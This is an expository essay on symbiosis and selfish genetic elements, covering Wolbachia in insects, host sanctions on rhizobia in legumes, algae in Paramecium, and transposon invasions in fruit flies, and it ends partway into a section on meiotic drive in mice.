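Aphids cannot reproduce without *Buchnera*, but most insects that carry the bacterium *Wolbachia* can live and breed without it. Yet Turelli, Katznelson and Ginsberg (2022), in *Why Wolbachia-induced cytoplasmic incompatibility is so common*, estimate that about half of all insect species carry it. Like mitochondria, *Wolbachia* is passed on by mothers in their eggs and almost never by fathers.

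A bacterium inherited this way spreads if infected females have more infected daughters than the average female has daughters, infected or not. *The spread of incompatibility-inducing parasites in sub-divided host populations* describes three ways this can happen. The bacterium can help its host, raise the proportion of daughters among its host's offspring, or reduce the number of offspring that uninfected females have, and only the first of these has to benefit the host.

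### Male killing and feminisation

In some *Adalia* ladybirds, *Wolbachia* kills the male embryos, and their sisters eat the eggs. The mother loses her sons, but the bacterium benefits, because the males would not have passed it on and the better-fed sisters carry it to the next generation.

Other strains turn genetic males into females, which can then transmit the bacterium. In some moths, a *Wolbachia* protein called Oscar blocks a host protein that starts male development, and the males die. *Single-cell genome analysis of a feminizing Wolbachia in Eurema butterflies* reports that a strain that feminises butterflies also carries the gene for Oscar, so male killing and feminisation may share an origin.

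Killing males doesn't always harm the host. Hoffmann and Cooper point out that the surviving sisters may face less competition for food and less inbreeding. But some insects have evolved nuclear genes that stop the killing, for the same reason that plants evolved genes that restore pollen.

### The threshold for incompatibility

The most common of these effects is cytoplasmic incompatibility, in which some or all of the embryos die when an infected male mates with an uninfected female. The embryos survive if the female carries the same strain. Two neighbouring *Wolbachia* genes cause this. The product of one, made in the male, kills the embryo unless the female makes the product of the other.

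Infected females therefore do better than uninfected ones only when infected males are common enough. Suppose that an uninfected female lays 100 eggs and an infected one 90, that every egg of an infected mother inherits the bacterium, and that half the embryos die in an incompatible mating:

| Infected share of the population | Surviving offspring per uninfected female | Surviving offspring per infected female | Infected share after 16 generations |
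|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 90 | 3% |
| 20% | 90 | 90 | 20% |
| 30% | 85 | 90 | 91% |

The infection can spread only once more than 20 percent of the population carries it. In this simple case, the threshold is the fraction of eggs that infected females lose divided by the fraction of embryos that incompatibility kills, or 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.

Real mothers don't infect every egg. Let F be the egg output of infected females relative to uninfected ones, and μ the fraction of their eggs that the bacterium misses. While the infection is rare, there are almost no infected males to kill anyone's embryos, so the number of infected females changes each generation by a factor of

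F(1 − μ)

If this is above 1, the infection can grow from a single female and has no threshold. If it is below 1, the infection declines unless something raises its frequency above the threshold.

Kriesner, Hoffmann and colleagues (2013), in *Rapid Sequential Spread of Two Wolbachia Variants in Drosophila simulans*, calculated the threshold infection rate above which a strain spreads, for one that misses 4.5 percent of eggs and kills 45 percent of incompatible embryos. If infected females lay 5 percent fewer eggs than uninfected ones, the threshold is 22 percent. If they lay 10 percent more, there is no threshold. The infection eventually settles at nearly the same level in both cases, 93 percent in the first and 94 percent in the second. A high infection rate therefore gives almost no information about whether the bacterium harms or helps its host.

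A harmful infection can cross the threshold by chance, but rarely in a large population. Turelli and colleagues simulated a single infected female entering a population of 1,000 females, carrying a strain that kills every incompatible embryo. A strain that reduced egg output by 5 percent took over about once in 500 attempts, compared with once in 20 for a strain that raised egg output by 1 percent.

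People can also release enough infected insects to push an infection past the threshold frequency above which it spreads. To reduce dengue, researchers put *Wolbachia* from a fruit fly into *Aedes aegypti* mosquitoes and released them in Australia. In the laboratory, the infected mosquitoes laid about 20 percent fewer eggs. *Deploying dengue-suppressing Wolbachia* puts the threshold at 21 percent or more. It also reports that after four years the infection had not established itself across a highway from one release site, although infected mosquitoes kept crossing. Inside release areas, such infections have stayed common for over a decade.

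### From cost to benefit in California

In the 1980s, biologists crossed *Drosophila simulans* fruit flies from southern and central California. Few eggs hatched when the males came from the south. *A Re-Examination of Wolbachia-Induced Cytoplasmic Incompatibility in California Drosophila simulans* describes how they traced the failure to *Wolbachia*. Within a decade the infection had spread more than 700 kilometres north, even though infected females in the laboratory laid 15 to 20 percent fewer eggs.

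For *From Parasite to Mutualist* (2007), Weeks, Turelli and colleagues repeated the measurement with flies caught in 2002 and 2004. They cured part of each family line with an antibiotic, then bred the flies for at least two generations without the drug before counting eggs. In the 2004 flies, infected females laid 10 percent more eggs than cured ones (95 percent confidence interval 3 to 18 percent). In the earlier measurement, infected females had laid 19 percent fewer. The reversal took less than 20 years, or about 200 fly generations.

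The bacterium had changed, not the fly. Infected laboratory flies descended from a 1988 catch still laid fewer eggs than cured ones. Weeks and colleagues then used repeated crosses to put the 1988 bacteria into flies with 2004 nuclear genes, and the 2004 bacteria into flies with 1988 nuclear genes. How many eggs a fly laid depended on which bacteria it carried, and its nuclear genes made no measurable difference. A new strain did not seem to have invaded, since the old and new bacteria were fully compatible and matched in the stretches of DNA the researchers compared.

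Incompatibility had not weakened. When young infected males mated with uninfected females, 92 percent of the embryos still died, and the tests could have detected a change of 8 percent or more.

It is less clear how much the infection ever harmed wild flies. Weeks and colleagues also reviewed nine earlier comparisons of wild-caught females. On average, infected females laid 8 percent fewer eggs than uninfected ones in 1988–89 and 3 percent more in 1992–93, but the difference between the two periods was not quite statistically significant.

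Evidence from Australia suggests that the infection may have helped wild flies even as it spread. Kriesner and colleagues followed an Australian strain that causes no detectable incompatibility. It rose from 5 percent of flies in 1993–94 to 57 percent in 1999, which it could do only by helping its hosts. The Californian strain then appeared in three widely separated regions. By 2012 it had replaced the first strain almost everywhere they sampled in the east. They calculate that it must have raised its hosts' fitness by about 8 percent to displace a helpful strain that quickly.

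Both the Californian and the Australian invasions spread roughly 100 kilometres a year, while the infection in *Aedes* mosquitoes advances about 100 metres a year. A few flies carried far ahead by people can start a new outbreak only if there is no threshold. Kriesner and colleagues therefore concluded that the Californian invasion, long the textbook case of spread by incompatibility, probably had no threshold either. The change in the laboratory measurements is well supported, but the wild infection may have been much less harmful at the start than those measurements suggested.

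### What selection acts on

Several *Wolbachia* variants can circulate in one fly population, and a female carrying one is usually protected from the embryo killing caused by the others. Selection then favours the variant with the highest F(1 − μ), the number of infected offspring per infected female, which does not include the strength of incompatibility. When a male's sperm kills the embryos of an uninfected female, all infected females benefit equally, including those whose variant kills nothing. A mutant that stops killing but still protects its carriers is therefore at no disadvantage, and it spreads if it also makes them lay slightly more eggs.

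This explains which traits changed in California. Raising egg output from 100 to 110 gives a variant an advantage of about 10 percent, enough to change its frequency noticeably within tens of generations. Halving the share of eggs left uninfected, from 4 to 2 percent, gives an advantage of only about 2 percent, which would take hundreds of generations to have a similar effect. Weeks and colleagues found higher egg output but no sign that transmission had improved.

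Vertical transmission therefore favours *Wolbachia* variants that benefit their host, but only through females, because males cannot transmit the bacterium. *Wolbachia* and its host share a close reproductive interest in the host's daughters but none in her sons. A variant gains nothing by sparing males or the embryos of uninfected females.

About half of the *Wolbachia* infections tested in arthropods cause incompatibility, so if selection doesn't favour it, something else must explain why it is so common. Selection does favour it slightly when a population is divided into small local ones, but a benefit to the host of around 0.1 percent is generally enough to outweigh that.

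Turelli and colleagues instead propose an explanation based on competition among strains across host species. *Wolbachia* occasionally jumps between species through interbreeding, parasitic wasps or shared food plants. Close relatives of the Californian strain have entered at least eight fruit fly species in about 15,000 years. A strain that causes even weak incompatibility stays in at least 80 percent of its host population, while strains that cause none rarely exceed 40 percent, so strains that cause incompatibility have more chances to jump. They also survive periods when they harm their hosts, because they stay above the threshold. The model shows that this process could explain the pattern, but biologists can't tell how much of it the process explains because they don't know the actual rates of jumping and loss.

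### Are the costs real?

Hoffmann and Cooper argue that biologists too readily call *Wolbachia* a parasite. They object that the word "manipulation" implies a harm that hasn't been measured. This objection is strongest for incompatibility, because a strain that causes it normally has to help its host before it can become common. In their view, the label therefore leaves out the trait that let the strain spread.

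According to the formulas, once the infection settles at a steady level, the average female leaves F(1 − μ) times as many surviving offspring as she would in a population without *Wolbachia*. If infected females lay 10 percent more eggs, the Californian figures give 5 percent more surviving offspring, even after subtracting the dead embryos. If infected females lay 5 percent fewer eggs, the result is 9 percent fewer surviving offspring. An infection that spread when it was rare because it helped its hosts therefore leaves the population better off for as long as it keeps helping them.

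But their claim that such strains "need to increase host fitness to initially spread" is too strong as a rule. Harmful strains occasionally become established by chance in small populations, and people deliberately established one through the mosquito releases. A strain can also remain common after it stops helping its hosts. The suppressor genes are good evidence that male killing harms at least some hosts.

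Hoffmann and Cooper also say that, in theory, incompatibility should weaken over time. Selection on the bacterium does not preserve the genes that kill embryos, while selection on the host favours resistance to them, because some eggs of infected mothers miss the bacterium and can die too. The genetic evidence fits this prediction, since *Wolbachia* lineages have repeatedly lost working copies of the killing genes while typically keeping the genes that protect embryos. But the process can be slow, as the unchanged incompatibility in California shows. A strain that loses incompatibility also loses the advantage that kept it common. In simulations of insects whose males hatch from unfertilised eggs, *Reciprocal Host–Wolbachia Interactions Shape Infection Persistence Upon Loss of Cytoplasmic Incompatibility* found that such a strain generally had to raise its hosts' egg output by about 5 percent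 to persist.

### A wasp that cannot make eggs alone

The wasp *Asobara tabida*, which lays its eggs in fruit fly larvae, depends on *Wolbachia* to reproduce. *Removing symbiotic Wolbachia bacteria specifically inhibits oogenesis in a parasitic wasp* reports that all the wasps tested from 13 populations carried it. Females cured with antibiotics were normal in size and activity but produced no mature eggs. Cured males were fertile. The same treatment did not affect egg production in a related wasp that has no *Wolbachia*, so the antibiotics themselves probably did not cause the effect.

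Each wasp carries three strains of Wolbachia. In *Intra-Individual Coexistence of a Wolbachia Strain Required for Host Oogenesis* (2004), Dedeine, Vavre and colleagues used low doses of antibiotic to breed wasps with only some of the strains. Females with one particular strain made about 255 eggs whether or not they had the other two. The researchers also dissected 78 females that had lost all three strains and found no eggs in any of them. The other two strains cause incompatibility, which kills about 78 percent of the daughters when a male carries a strain that his mate lacks.

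The wasp needs the bacterium because of the way its cells die. Developing eggs depend on programmed cell death, in which cells destroy themselves on cue, and animals also use it against infection. Pannebakker, Loppin and colleagues (2007), in *Parasitic inhibition of cell death facilitates symbiosis*, found that *Wolbachia* influences this process in the wasp. *Wolbachia and the insect immune system* sets out the history they propose:

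1. The wasp's cells respond to infection by destroying themselves.
2. *Wolbachia* suppresses the response, which also disturbs egg development.
3. The wasp evolves a stronger death signal, which restores normal egg development while the bacterium is present.
4. Without the bacterium, nothing holds the stronger signal back, and the egg chambers die.

At the end of this sequence, the wasp lays no more eggs than its uninfected ancestors did, but it can't lay any without *Wolbachia*. Sullivan proposed the same route to dependence in general terms, but with an enzyme instead of cell death.

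The dependence seems to be recent. Kremer, Charif and colleagues (2012), in *Influence of Wolbachia on host gene expression in an obligatory symbiosis*, note that no other *Asobara* species needs *Wolbachia* to make eggs. The dependence also varies within the species, since females cured of *Wolbachia* make no eggs if they come from a French population but make a few eggs that die early if they come from a Canadian one.

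It is plausible but unproven that the wasp never gained from *Wolbachia*. Dedeine and colleagues point out that the essential strain may have raised egg production when it first arrived, as *Wolbachia* does in another parasitic wasp. It may also have spread with the help of incompatibility, caused either by that strain itself or by the other two. We can't tell which of these happened from the wasp's present need for *Wolbachia*.

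Even a strain that kills males can become necessary to its host. Biologists think the feminising factor of the moth *Ostrinia furnacalis* stopped working or disappeared during the insect's long association with *Wolbachia*, according to *Complete transition from chromosomal to cytoplasmic sex determination during prolonged Wolbachia symbiosis*. Infected moths now rely on Oscar, the bacterial protein that kills their sons, to make their daughters female.

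## Legumes and Paramecium: partners that are rewarded or punished

Unlike *Wolbachia*, which benefits when its host has more daughters, the bacteria in a clover's roots have no such stake in the plant's offspring, because each seedling takes up its own bacteria from the soil. A seedling often takes up several strains at once, and some of their descendants return to the soil when the root tissue housing them dies. In the model of Lynch and colleagues, this much mixing would lead symbionts to exploit their hosts.

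Bacteria called rhizobia live in nodules, small swellings on the roots of clover, peas, soybeans and other legumes. There they fix nitrogen, which means they turn nitrogen gas into ammonia that the plant can use. In return, the plant supplies carbon compounds made by photosynthesis. Rhizobia fix far more nitrogen than they need, which takes energy they could use for their own growth. Strains that fix little or none are common in some soils, but they have not displaced the helpful ones.

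### Choosing, sanctioning and confining

*Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* distinguishes two ways a plant might favour helpful bacterial strains. In *partner choice*, the plant forms nodules with some strains rather than others. In *sanctions*, nodules form first, and the plant then cuts off resources to strains that deliver little nitrogen. Both differ from *confinement*, as in weevils, in which the host limits where and how much a symbiont multiplies, regardless of how useful it is.

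Legumes reject some strains early, including some that make toxins, according to *Lotus japonicus alters in planta fitness of Mesorhizobium loti*. But they seem unable to tell in advance how much nitrogen a strain will fix. *Competition, Nodule Occupancy, and Persistence of Inoculant Strains* cites experiments in which a mutant that could not fix nitrogen competed for nodules about as well as its normal parent. If plants favour strains that fix more nitrogen, they probably do it mainly through sanctions.

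### Soybeans in argon

In 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues tested whether soybeans punish bacteria that fail to supply nitrogen. They kept normally cooperative bacteria from fixing much nitrogen by replacing the air around the roots with a mixture of argon and oxygen containing only a trace of it. By their estimate, this cut nitrogen fixation to about 1 percent of normal. The bacteria in argon belonged to the same strain as those in ordinary air, so genetic differences could not explain the results.

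They did this to whole plants, to one half of a divided root system and to single nodules. In all three experiments, bacteria that had stopped fixing nitrogen multiplied less, and their reproductive success fell by about half. Bacteria from these nodules also survived less well during five months in sand. If soybeans treated all nodules alike, the bacteria that stopped fixing nitrogen should have had more energy left for growth and multiplied more.

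A whole plant in argon runs short of nitrogen, so it might simply be too weak to feed its nodules. The other two experiments avoid this problem because each plant had working nodules as well as failed ones. The plants put more resources into the working nodules, which grew heavier.

The plant probably imposes the sanction by restricting oxygen. Within 48 hours, the failed nodules let in less oxygen and contained less of it. If the plant had mainly cut their sugar supply, the bacteria would have used less oxygen, and the level inside the nodules would have risen. The bacteria probably weren't short of nitrogen themselves, because Kiers and colleagues calculated that even 1 percent of normal fixation would have let them quadruple during the ten-day test on single nodules.

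*How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* raises an objection to a later experiment that used the same method. Bacteria deprived of nitrogen gas by keeping them in argon may not save as much energy as a strain that naturally fixes less, so a real cheat might do better than they did.

Experiments with mutants avoid this problem, but their results conflict. *Control of the rhizobium–legume symbiosis by the plant nitrogen demand* cites several reports that, in soybeans and *Medicago* (the genus that includes alfalfa), bacteria that could not fix nitrogen did not necessarily reproduce less inside nodules.

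### How peas compare their nodules

The timing of the counts may explain part of the conflict. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, gave pea plants pairs of strains drawn from three. One fixed the normal amount of nitrogen, one about 30 percent of it, and one none. After 28 days, nodules with the non-fixing strain contained more bacteria able to reproduce than nodules with the normal strain, but the non-fixing bacteria were much smaller, a sign of starvation. An earlier study of the same system found that the number of living bacteria in sanctioned nodules had collapsed by day 56. A count at four weeks could therefore make cheating look beneficial to the bacteria when a count at eight weeks would not.

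Pea nodules contain two kinds of bacterial cell. Some swell into bacteroids, which fix nitrogen but can never live freely again. The others can still reproduce and return to the soil. Starving the bacteroids alone would not directly reduce a strain's descendants, so an effective sanction must also harm the cells that reproduce. In soybeans, the nitrogen-fixing cells can also reproduce.

How a pea plant treats a nodule also depends on the other nodules it has. The plant continued to support nodules of the strain that fixed 30 percent when that strain shared the plant with the non-fixing strain. When it shared a plant with the normal strain, its nodules contained far fewer bacteroids and their cells broke down earlier. A mediocre strain can therefore escape sanctions if the plant has no better strain.

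### Cheats that share a nodule

Two strains can also occupy the same nodule, which could let a good strain shield a poor one from punishment. Underwood and colleagues cite mixed-nodule frequencies above 20 percent, and *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* reports that mixed nodules are common in wild lupines. In alfalfa, *Mixed Nodule Infection in Sinorhizobium meliloti–Medicago sativa Symbiosis* found that plants with both a good and a poor strain grew about as well as plants with only good ones, apparently because nitrogen from the good strain masked the other's failure.

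Peas treated the two strains in a mixed nodule alike. The strains had about the same number of bacteroids, and plant cells containing either one broke down at the same time. The peas sanctioned the nodule as a whole at an intermediate level, leaving it with fewer bacteroids than a nodule of the normal strain but more than a nodule of the non-fixing strain. Underwood and colleagues conclude that sharing a nodule gives a cheat little protection.

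That conclusion may be too strong. Inside the mixed nodules, more bacteria of the non-fixing strain than of the normal strain were able to reproduce, and Underwood and colleagues did not count how many of either survived to eight weeks. The sanction also affected both strains. Competition inside a nodule can therefore favour the non-fixing strain even while the plant favours nodules with fewer non-fixing bacteria, much as selection within hosts can conflict with selection between them.

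Some legumes may be able to sanction parts of a nodule. In studies of *Mimosa*, *Lotus* and *Acmispon*, plant cells containing a poor strain died earlier than other cells in the same nodule. But a soybean study found no clear difference in metabolism between the parts of a nodule occupied by fixing and non-fixing bacteria.

### Bacteria in fertilised soil

Legumes need rhizobia less when the soil is rich in nitrogen. Since 1989, researchers at the Kellogg Biological Station in Michigan have fertilised one plot in each of six pairs. For *Long‐term nitrogen addition causes the evolution of less‐cooperative mutualists* (2015), Weese, Heath and colleagues collected rhizobia from the fertilised and unfertilised plots after 22 years and gave them to plants in a greenhouse. Plants with bacteria from the fertilised plots produced 17 to 30 percent less biomass and contained less chlorophyll. According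 to the University of Illinois' *Long-term nitrogen fertilizer use disrupts plant-microbe mutualisms*, the same families of rhizobia lived in both kinds of plot, so the difference came from evolution within them.

*Ecological genomics of mutualism decline in nitrogen-fixing bacteria* (Klinger, Lau and Heath, 2016) found genetic evidence that the nitrogen had changed selection on the bacteria. Part of the difference in how well strains helped plants came from genes on a plasmid, a piece of DNA that is separate from the main chromosome and that bacteria can pass to one another.

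In *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026) gave clover seedlings small amounts of soil from plots that had been either fertilised for 33 years or left unfertilised, but no extra nitrogen. Seedlings given soil from the fertilised plots produced 55 percent less biomass above ground than the others. Clover's main bacterial partner was about a third as common in the fertilised field soil, and seedlings were less likely to form nodules when it was scarce. A plasmid type associated with poor partners was more than 28 times as common in the nodules of seedlings given fertilised soil. Bedwell and colleagues estimate that the shortage of partners and their lower quality contributed about equally to the reduced growth, although the estimated effect of the plasmid fell just short of statistical significance.

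One possible explanation is that fertilised plants relaxed their sanctions, so poor strains lost less by cheating, but the evidence is mixed. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* reports that nodules changed when the bacteria were prevented from fixing nitrogen, and also when the bacteria could fix it normally but the plant was heavily fertilised. This suggests that a plant with enough nitrogen withdraws support from good bacteria too. But in a soybean experiment described in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?*, added nitrate reduced bacterial reproduction by the same proportion in good and poor nodules, so the good bacteria kept their relative advantage, at least in the short term.

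Fertiliser also reduces light and the number of legumes in the plot, according to GEMS's *untangling multiple ecological drivers of rhizobium evolution under nitrogen enrichment*, a project description. Rhizobia may then spend more generations in the soil, where helping a plant brings them no benefit. The plots show that bacteria can evolve to help less where plants need them less, but not that weaker sanctions were the cause.

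It is also unclear whether the bacteria would become cooperative again if fertilising stopped. Jennifer Lau, who worked on the original study, told the Long Term Ecological Research (LTER) Network that finding out would require further experiments.

### Algae in separate compartments

*Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled organism that lives in ponds, carries several hundred green algae of the genus *Chlorella*. The algae provide sugar and oxygen, and the host provides nitrogen. Daughter cells inherit algae from the host. The partners can also live apart, and a host without algae can take up new ones from the water.

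Lowe, Minter and colleagues (2016), in *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis*, grew hosts with and without algae at different light levels.

| Light | Effect of algae on the host | Algae per host |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | Harmful; hosts with algae died faster than they reproduced | Fewer than in dim light |
| Dim | No benefit | Most |
| Bright | Growth 2 to 5 times as fast, with the larger gain when food was scarce | Fewest |

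Algae removed from the hosts grew best in bright light, so too much light did not cause their low numbers inside hosts in those conditions. Lowe and colleagues think the host limits its algae in bright light because each one produces more sugar there, so the host needs fewer of them. The algae also photosynthesised less efficiently inside hosts, which suggests that the host restricts their nitrogen. Some algae escaped and lived freely in dim light, where the host gained nothing from them, but none did in bright light.

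There was no light level at which both partners did better together than apart, and Lowe and colleagues conclude that the host exploits the algae. But the free algae had the whole flask to grow in, and the flask contained none of the predators and viruses that a host can protect them from.

Algae can benefit from living inside Paramecium when nutrients are scarce. Okada, Fujiwara and colleagues (2025), in *The closed nutrient recycling system in the Paramecium-Chlorella photosymbiosis*, kept the partners together and separately in the light, without prey or added nitrogen. Algae living alone lost most of their colour within two weeks, and hosts without algae all died by day 17. Together, they survived for up to five weeks. The host digested some of its algae, and the rest grew on the nutrients this released.

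Paramecium keeps each alga in its own membrane compartment, which it can turn into a digestive one. It could therefore punish poor algae individually, but biologists do not know which signals indicate to the host how well an alga is performing. *Mutualism on the edge* (Jenkins, 2024) notes that the host may digest all its algae if photosynthesis fails. Okada and colleagues found that hosts digest algae even when other food is available. Hosts may therefore digest them partly as food, rather than to punish the less productive ones.

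### Why mass digestion may harm the host

Digesting many algae at once may harm the host. The host has a defence called RNA interference, in which an enzyme called Dicer cuts foreign RNA into short pieces and the cell silences genes whose RNA matches those pieces. Some algal genes closely resemble the host's, so RNA from digested algae can cause the host to silence its own genes.

Jenkins, Maguire and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent RNA–RNA interactions can promote stability in a facultative phototrophic endosymbiosis*, tested this with a drug that stops algae from making proteins but does not directly harm the host. The hosts digested their algae and then multiplied more slowly. Partly silencing Dicer restored most of the growth without replacing the algae's sugar, which suggests that losing the sugar was not the main cause of the slowdown. The researchers also gave hosts artificial RNA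 containing ten short stretches of algal sequence that nearly matched host genes. This slowed the hosts' growth too, and silencing Dicer again reduced the harm.

It is uncertain whether this happens in ponds. The biologist William Martin objected in Quanta Magazine's *RNA Brakes May Stabilize a Cellular Symbiosis* (2021) that hosts kept in the dark digest their algae slowly and incompletely, while the drug acts fast. The hosts studied by Okada and colleagues digested algae for weeks and outlived hosts without algae, so any such harm probably matters only when many algae break down together.

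This mechanism would also protect useless algae. In the experiment, digesting the algae harmed the host even though the drug had already disabled them. That harm may keep a host from destroying all its algae, but it does not favour productive algae over unproductive ones.

A host that controls its algae can still become dependent on them. Minter, Lowe and colleagues compared different pairs of hosts and algae and concluded that the host is more likely than the alga to evolve dependence on its partner.

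### What sanctions require

A simple calculation shows when sanctions can stop cheats from spreading. Suppose that a cheat would leave 1 + g times as many descendants as a cooperator if the host did nothing. Sanctions remove a fraction s of a cheat's descendants, but they reach only a fraction p of cheats and never harm cooperators. Cheating then fails to pay if

(1 + g)(1 − ps) < 1

If a sanction halves a cheat's reproduction, s is 0.5:

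| Share of cheats the sanction reaches | Reproductive advantage above which cheating pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 67% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 11% |

To punish most cheats, the host must be able to measure what its partners deliver. Peas appear to respond to nitrogen, which is a good measure of what rhizobia contribute. But a partner might influence the host's response without helping it. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* suggests that rhizobia could chemically alter the plant's metabolism and so multiply regardless of how much they help.

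The host must also be able to treat partners separately. If a sanction halves the reproduction of every strain in a mixed nodule, the cheat keeps its full advantage over the cooperator beside it. The hosts in Frean and Abraham's simulations avoided this problem by responding to each symbiont individually.

Finally, the host must still need the service enough to favour the partners that provide it. A plant that gets nitrogen from fertiliser gains less by supporting good rhizobia, and if it withdraws support from all strains equally, it no longer favours the good ones. Even a plant that needs nitrogen may tolerate a mediocre strain if no better one is available.

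Confinement, as in weevils, does not depend on any of these conditions, but it does not reward the more useful bacteria either.

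## Transposons and meiotic drivers: selfish genes and their suppression

A pea plant can starve a nodule that supplies little nitrogen, but a cell can't refuse to copy a useless stretch of DNA, because it copies each chromosome whole. Apart from chance, most useless stretches stay about equally common from one generation to the next, while selfish genetic elements become more common. Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (2026). Transposons, or jumping genes, multiply within the genome. Meiotic drivers get into more than half of the working sperm, eggs or spores, often by disabling those that don't carry the driver.

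Ågren and Clark (2018), in *Selfish genetic elements*, credit two papers published together in *Nature* in 1980, one by Leslie Orgel and Francis Crick and the other by Ford Doolittle and Carmen Sapienza, with bringing the idea of selfish DNA to a wide audience. The idea was controversial, but transposons now look hard for species to avoid. They make up 3 percent of the genome in yeast and 78 percent in Antarctic krill, according to Beaumont, Selvaraju and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid emergence of non-autonomous elements may stop P-element invasions*.

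### Why sex helps transposons spread

Some transposons copy and paste. The cell makes an RNA copy of the transposon, and enzymes turn the copy back into DNA and insert it somewhere else. Other transposons cut and paste. These can also multiply, because the cell often repairs the gap they leave by copying the matching stretch of a sister chromosome, which puts the transposon back in its old place as well.

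In an organism that reproduces without sex, all these copies stay in one line of descent. If they harm their carriers, that line shrinks and the transposon becomes rarer with it. Sex mixes the chromosomes of two lines in every generation, so a transposon can leave the line it has damaged.

Suppose a fly inherits one copy of a transposon from its father and none from its mother. Half of the fly's offspring would normally inherit it. If the transposon first copies itself onto a second chromosome, three-quarters of the offspring inherit at least one copy. In a stable population, each fly leaves two surviving offspring on average, so one carrier produces 1.5 carriers. A transposon that keeps copying itself at this rate spreads even if carriers have almost a third fewer offspring than other flies.

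Real transposons multiply more slowly. *Experimentally evolving Drosophila erecta populations* reports that the P-element, a transposon, increased by about 22 percent per generation in *D. erecta*, compared with 15 percent in *Drosophila simulans* kept in warm conditions. At 15 percent, its numbers grow sixteenfold in 20 generations.

### The P-element's two invasions

The P-element is a cut-and-paste transposon that entered *Drosophila melanogaster*, the common laboratory fruit fly, from a distant relative in Central and South America. Hill, Schlötterer and Betancourt (2016), in *Hybrid Dysgenesis in Drosophila simulans Associated with a Rapid Invasion*, report that collectors caught the first known wild carrier in 1954. By 1974 most wild strains had the P-element.

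Geneticists discovered the damage when they crossed wild males with females from old laboratory stocks, whose ancestors were collected before the invasion. Many offspring were sterile, with shrunken ovaries or testes, and they had more new mutations than usual. The reverse cross, between wild females and laboratory males, produced healthy offspring even though they had the same nuclear genes.

Females that carry the P-element put small RNA molecules called piRNAs into their eggs. These match the P-element's sequence and guide proteins that block its activity. Eggs from the laboratory females had none of these piRNAs, so P-elements from the father moved freely and broke the offspring's DNA.

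The related species *D. simulans* stayed free of the P-element for decades. Hill and colleagues tested 631 samples collected between 1984 and 2014. They first found the P-element in flies from 2006, and by 2013 almost every sample had it. The spread took about 7 years, compared with about 20 in *D. melanogaster*. Growing trade in fruit may have carried the flies faster, and the P-element seems to cause less sterility in *D. simulans*.

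Wierzbicki, Pianezza and colleagues (2025), in *On the origin of the P-element invasion in Drosophila simulans*, investigated why the second invasion started so late. The P-element in *D. simulans* differs by one DNA letter from the usual version in *D. melanogaster*, but it does not seem to have needed that mutation to spread. When they injected the usual version into *D. simulans*, it spread in all three test populations. The invasion probably started late because transposons rarely cross between species. They infer from the variants found around the world that a single transfer started it, most likely in or near Tasmania.

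In these experiments, the number of P-elements levelled off after 20 to 30 generations, at 10 to 15 copies per genome in *D. simulans* and about 20 in *D. melanogaster*.

### A record of past invaders

Flies make many of their piRNAs from parts of the genome called piRNA clusters, which are full of broken transposons. According to the standard explanation, the trap model, a new transposon multiplies until a copy happens to land in a cluster. The cell then makes piRNAs from that copy, and these silence the other copies elsewhere in the genome. Flies with such an insertion suffer less damage, so selection favours it. The clusters therefore hold a record of earlier invasions.

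Rafanel, Protsenko and colleagues (2026), in *Retrovirus insertions in host transcripts trigger de novo piRNA immunity*, found that this explanation is incomplete. They studied *Tirant*, a retrovirus-like transposon that entered *D. melanogaster* in the mid-twentieth century. In most strains, the silencing came from a *Tirant* copy in the *flamenco* cluster, as the trap model predicts. In others, *Tirant* had landed backwards in a non-coding part near the end of an ordinary gene. When the cell read that gene, it also produced RNA complementary to *Tirant*'s, which it cut into piRNAs. These silenced *Tirant* just as strongly, whichever gene it had landed in. A fly population therefore has many more places where a chance insertion can start its defence.

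An invasion can also stall without piRNAs. Beaumont and colleagues put the P-element into three populations of 250 flies and followed them for about 100 generations. In two populations, piRNAs appeared and the P-element levelled off at 20 to 26 copies per genome. In the third, it levelled off at about 7 copies even though hardly any piRNAs had appeared.

In that third population, only 2 percent of the P-elements were still complete, compared with 50 and 58 percent in the other two. The incomplete copies had lost their middle sections and couldn't make the enzyme that moves P-elements. Such copies can still move by using the enzyme from complete copies, and some probably make faulty proteins that block it. They had apparently become parasites of the complete copies and crowded them out. The population may now resist a new invasion, but it has few complete P-elements that could invade another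 species.

Sometimes neither brake works. Beaumont and colleagues cite laboratory populations that failed to develop a piRNA defence and suffered badly, and one experimental population that died out. How well piRNAs explain the damage also varies. *Levels of P-element-induced hybrid dysgenesis in Drosophila simulans* reports that the severity of the sterility in *D. simulans* doesn't correlate with the amount of P-element piRNA.

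A defence against one transposon gives little protection against an unrelated one. Rafanel and colleagues count at least ten transposon invasions of *D. melanogaster* in the past two centuries. *Genomes of historical specimens reveal multiple invasions of LTR retrotransposons* uses museum flies to date some of the earliest. *Spoink, a LTR retrotransposon, invaded D. melanogaster populations in the 1990s* (Pianezza, Scarpa and colleagues, 2024) describes an invasion that geneticists had missed, and *The ongoing invasion of the endogenous retrovirus Kuruka* describes one still in progress.

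| Transposon | Invasion of *D. melanogaster* |
|---|---|
| *Blood*, *Opus* and *412* | between 1850 and 1933 |
| *Tirant* and the I-element | 1930–1950 |
| *Hobo* | around 1955 |
| P-element | 1950–1980 |
| *Spoink* | 1983–1993 |
| *Kuruka* | under way |

Silenced transposons remain in the genome, where mutations gradually destroy them. In the long run, a transposon survives mainly by reaching a species that has no defence against it yet.

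### Meiotic drive in mice

Meiosis, the cell division that produces sperm, eggs and spores, normally gives both versions of a gene an equal chance of being passed on. A meiotic driver skews these odds in its own favor.

The *t*-haplotype is a block of genes on chromosome 17 of the house mouse. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports that fathers with one *t* chromosome and one normal one passed the *t* to 89.7 percent of their 175 pups. Mothers with one of each passed it to 51.8 percent of 203 pups, which is consistent with an even chance.

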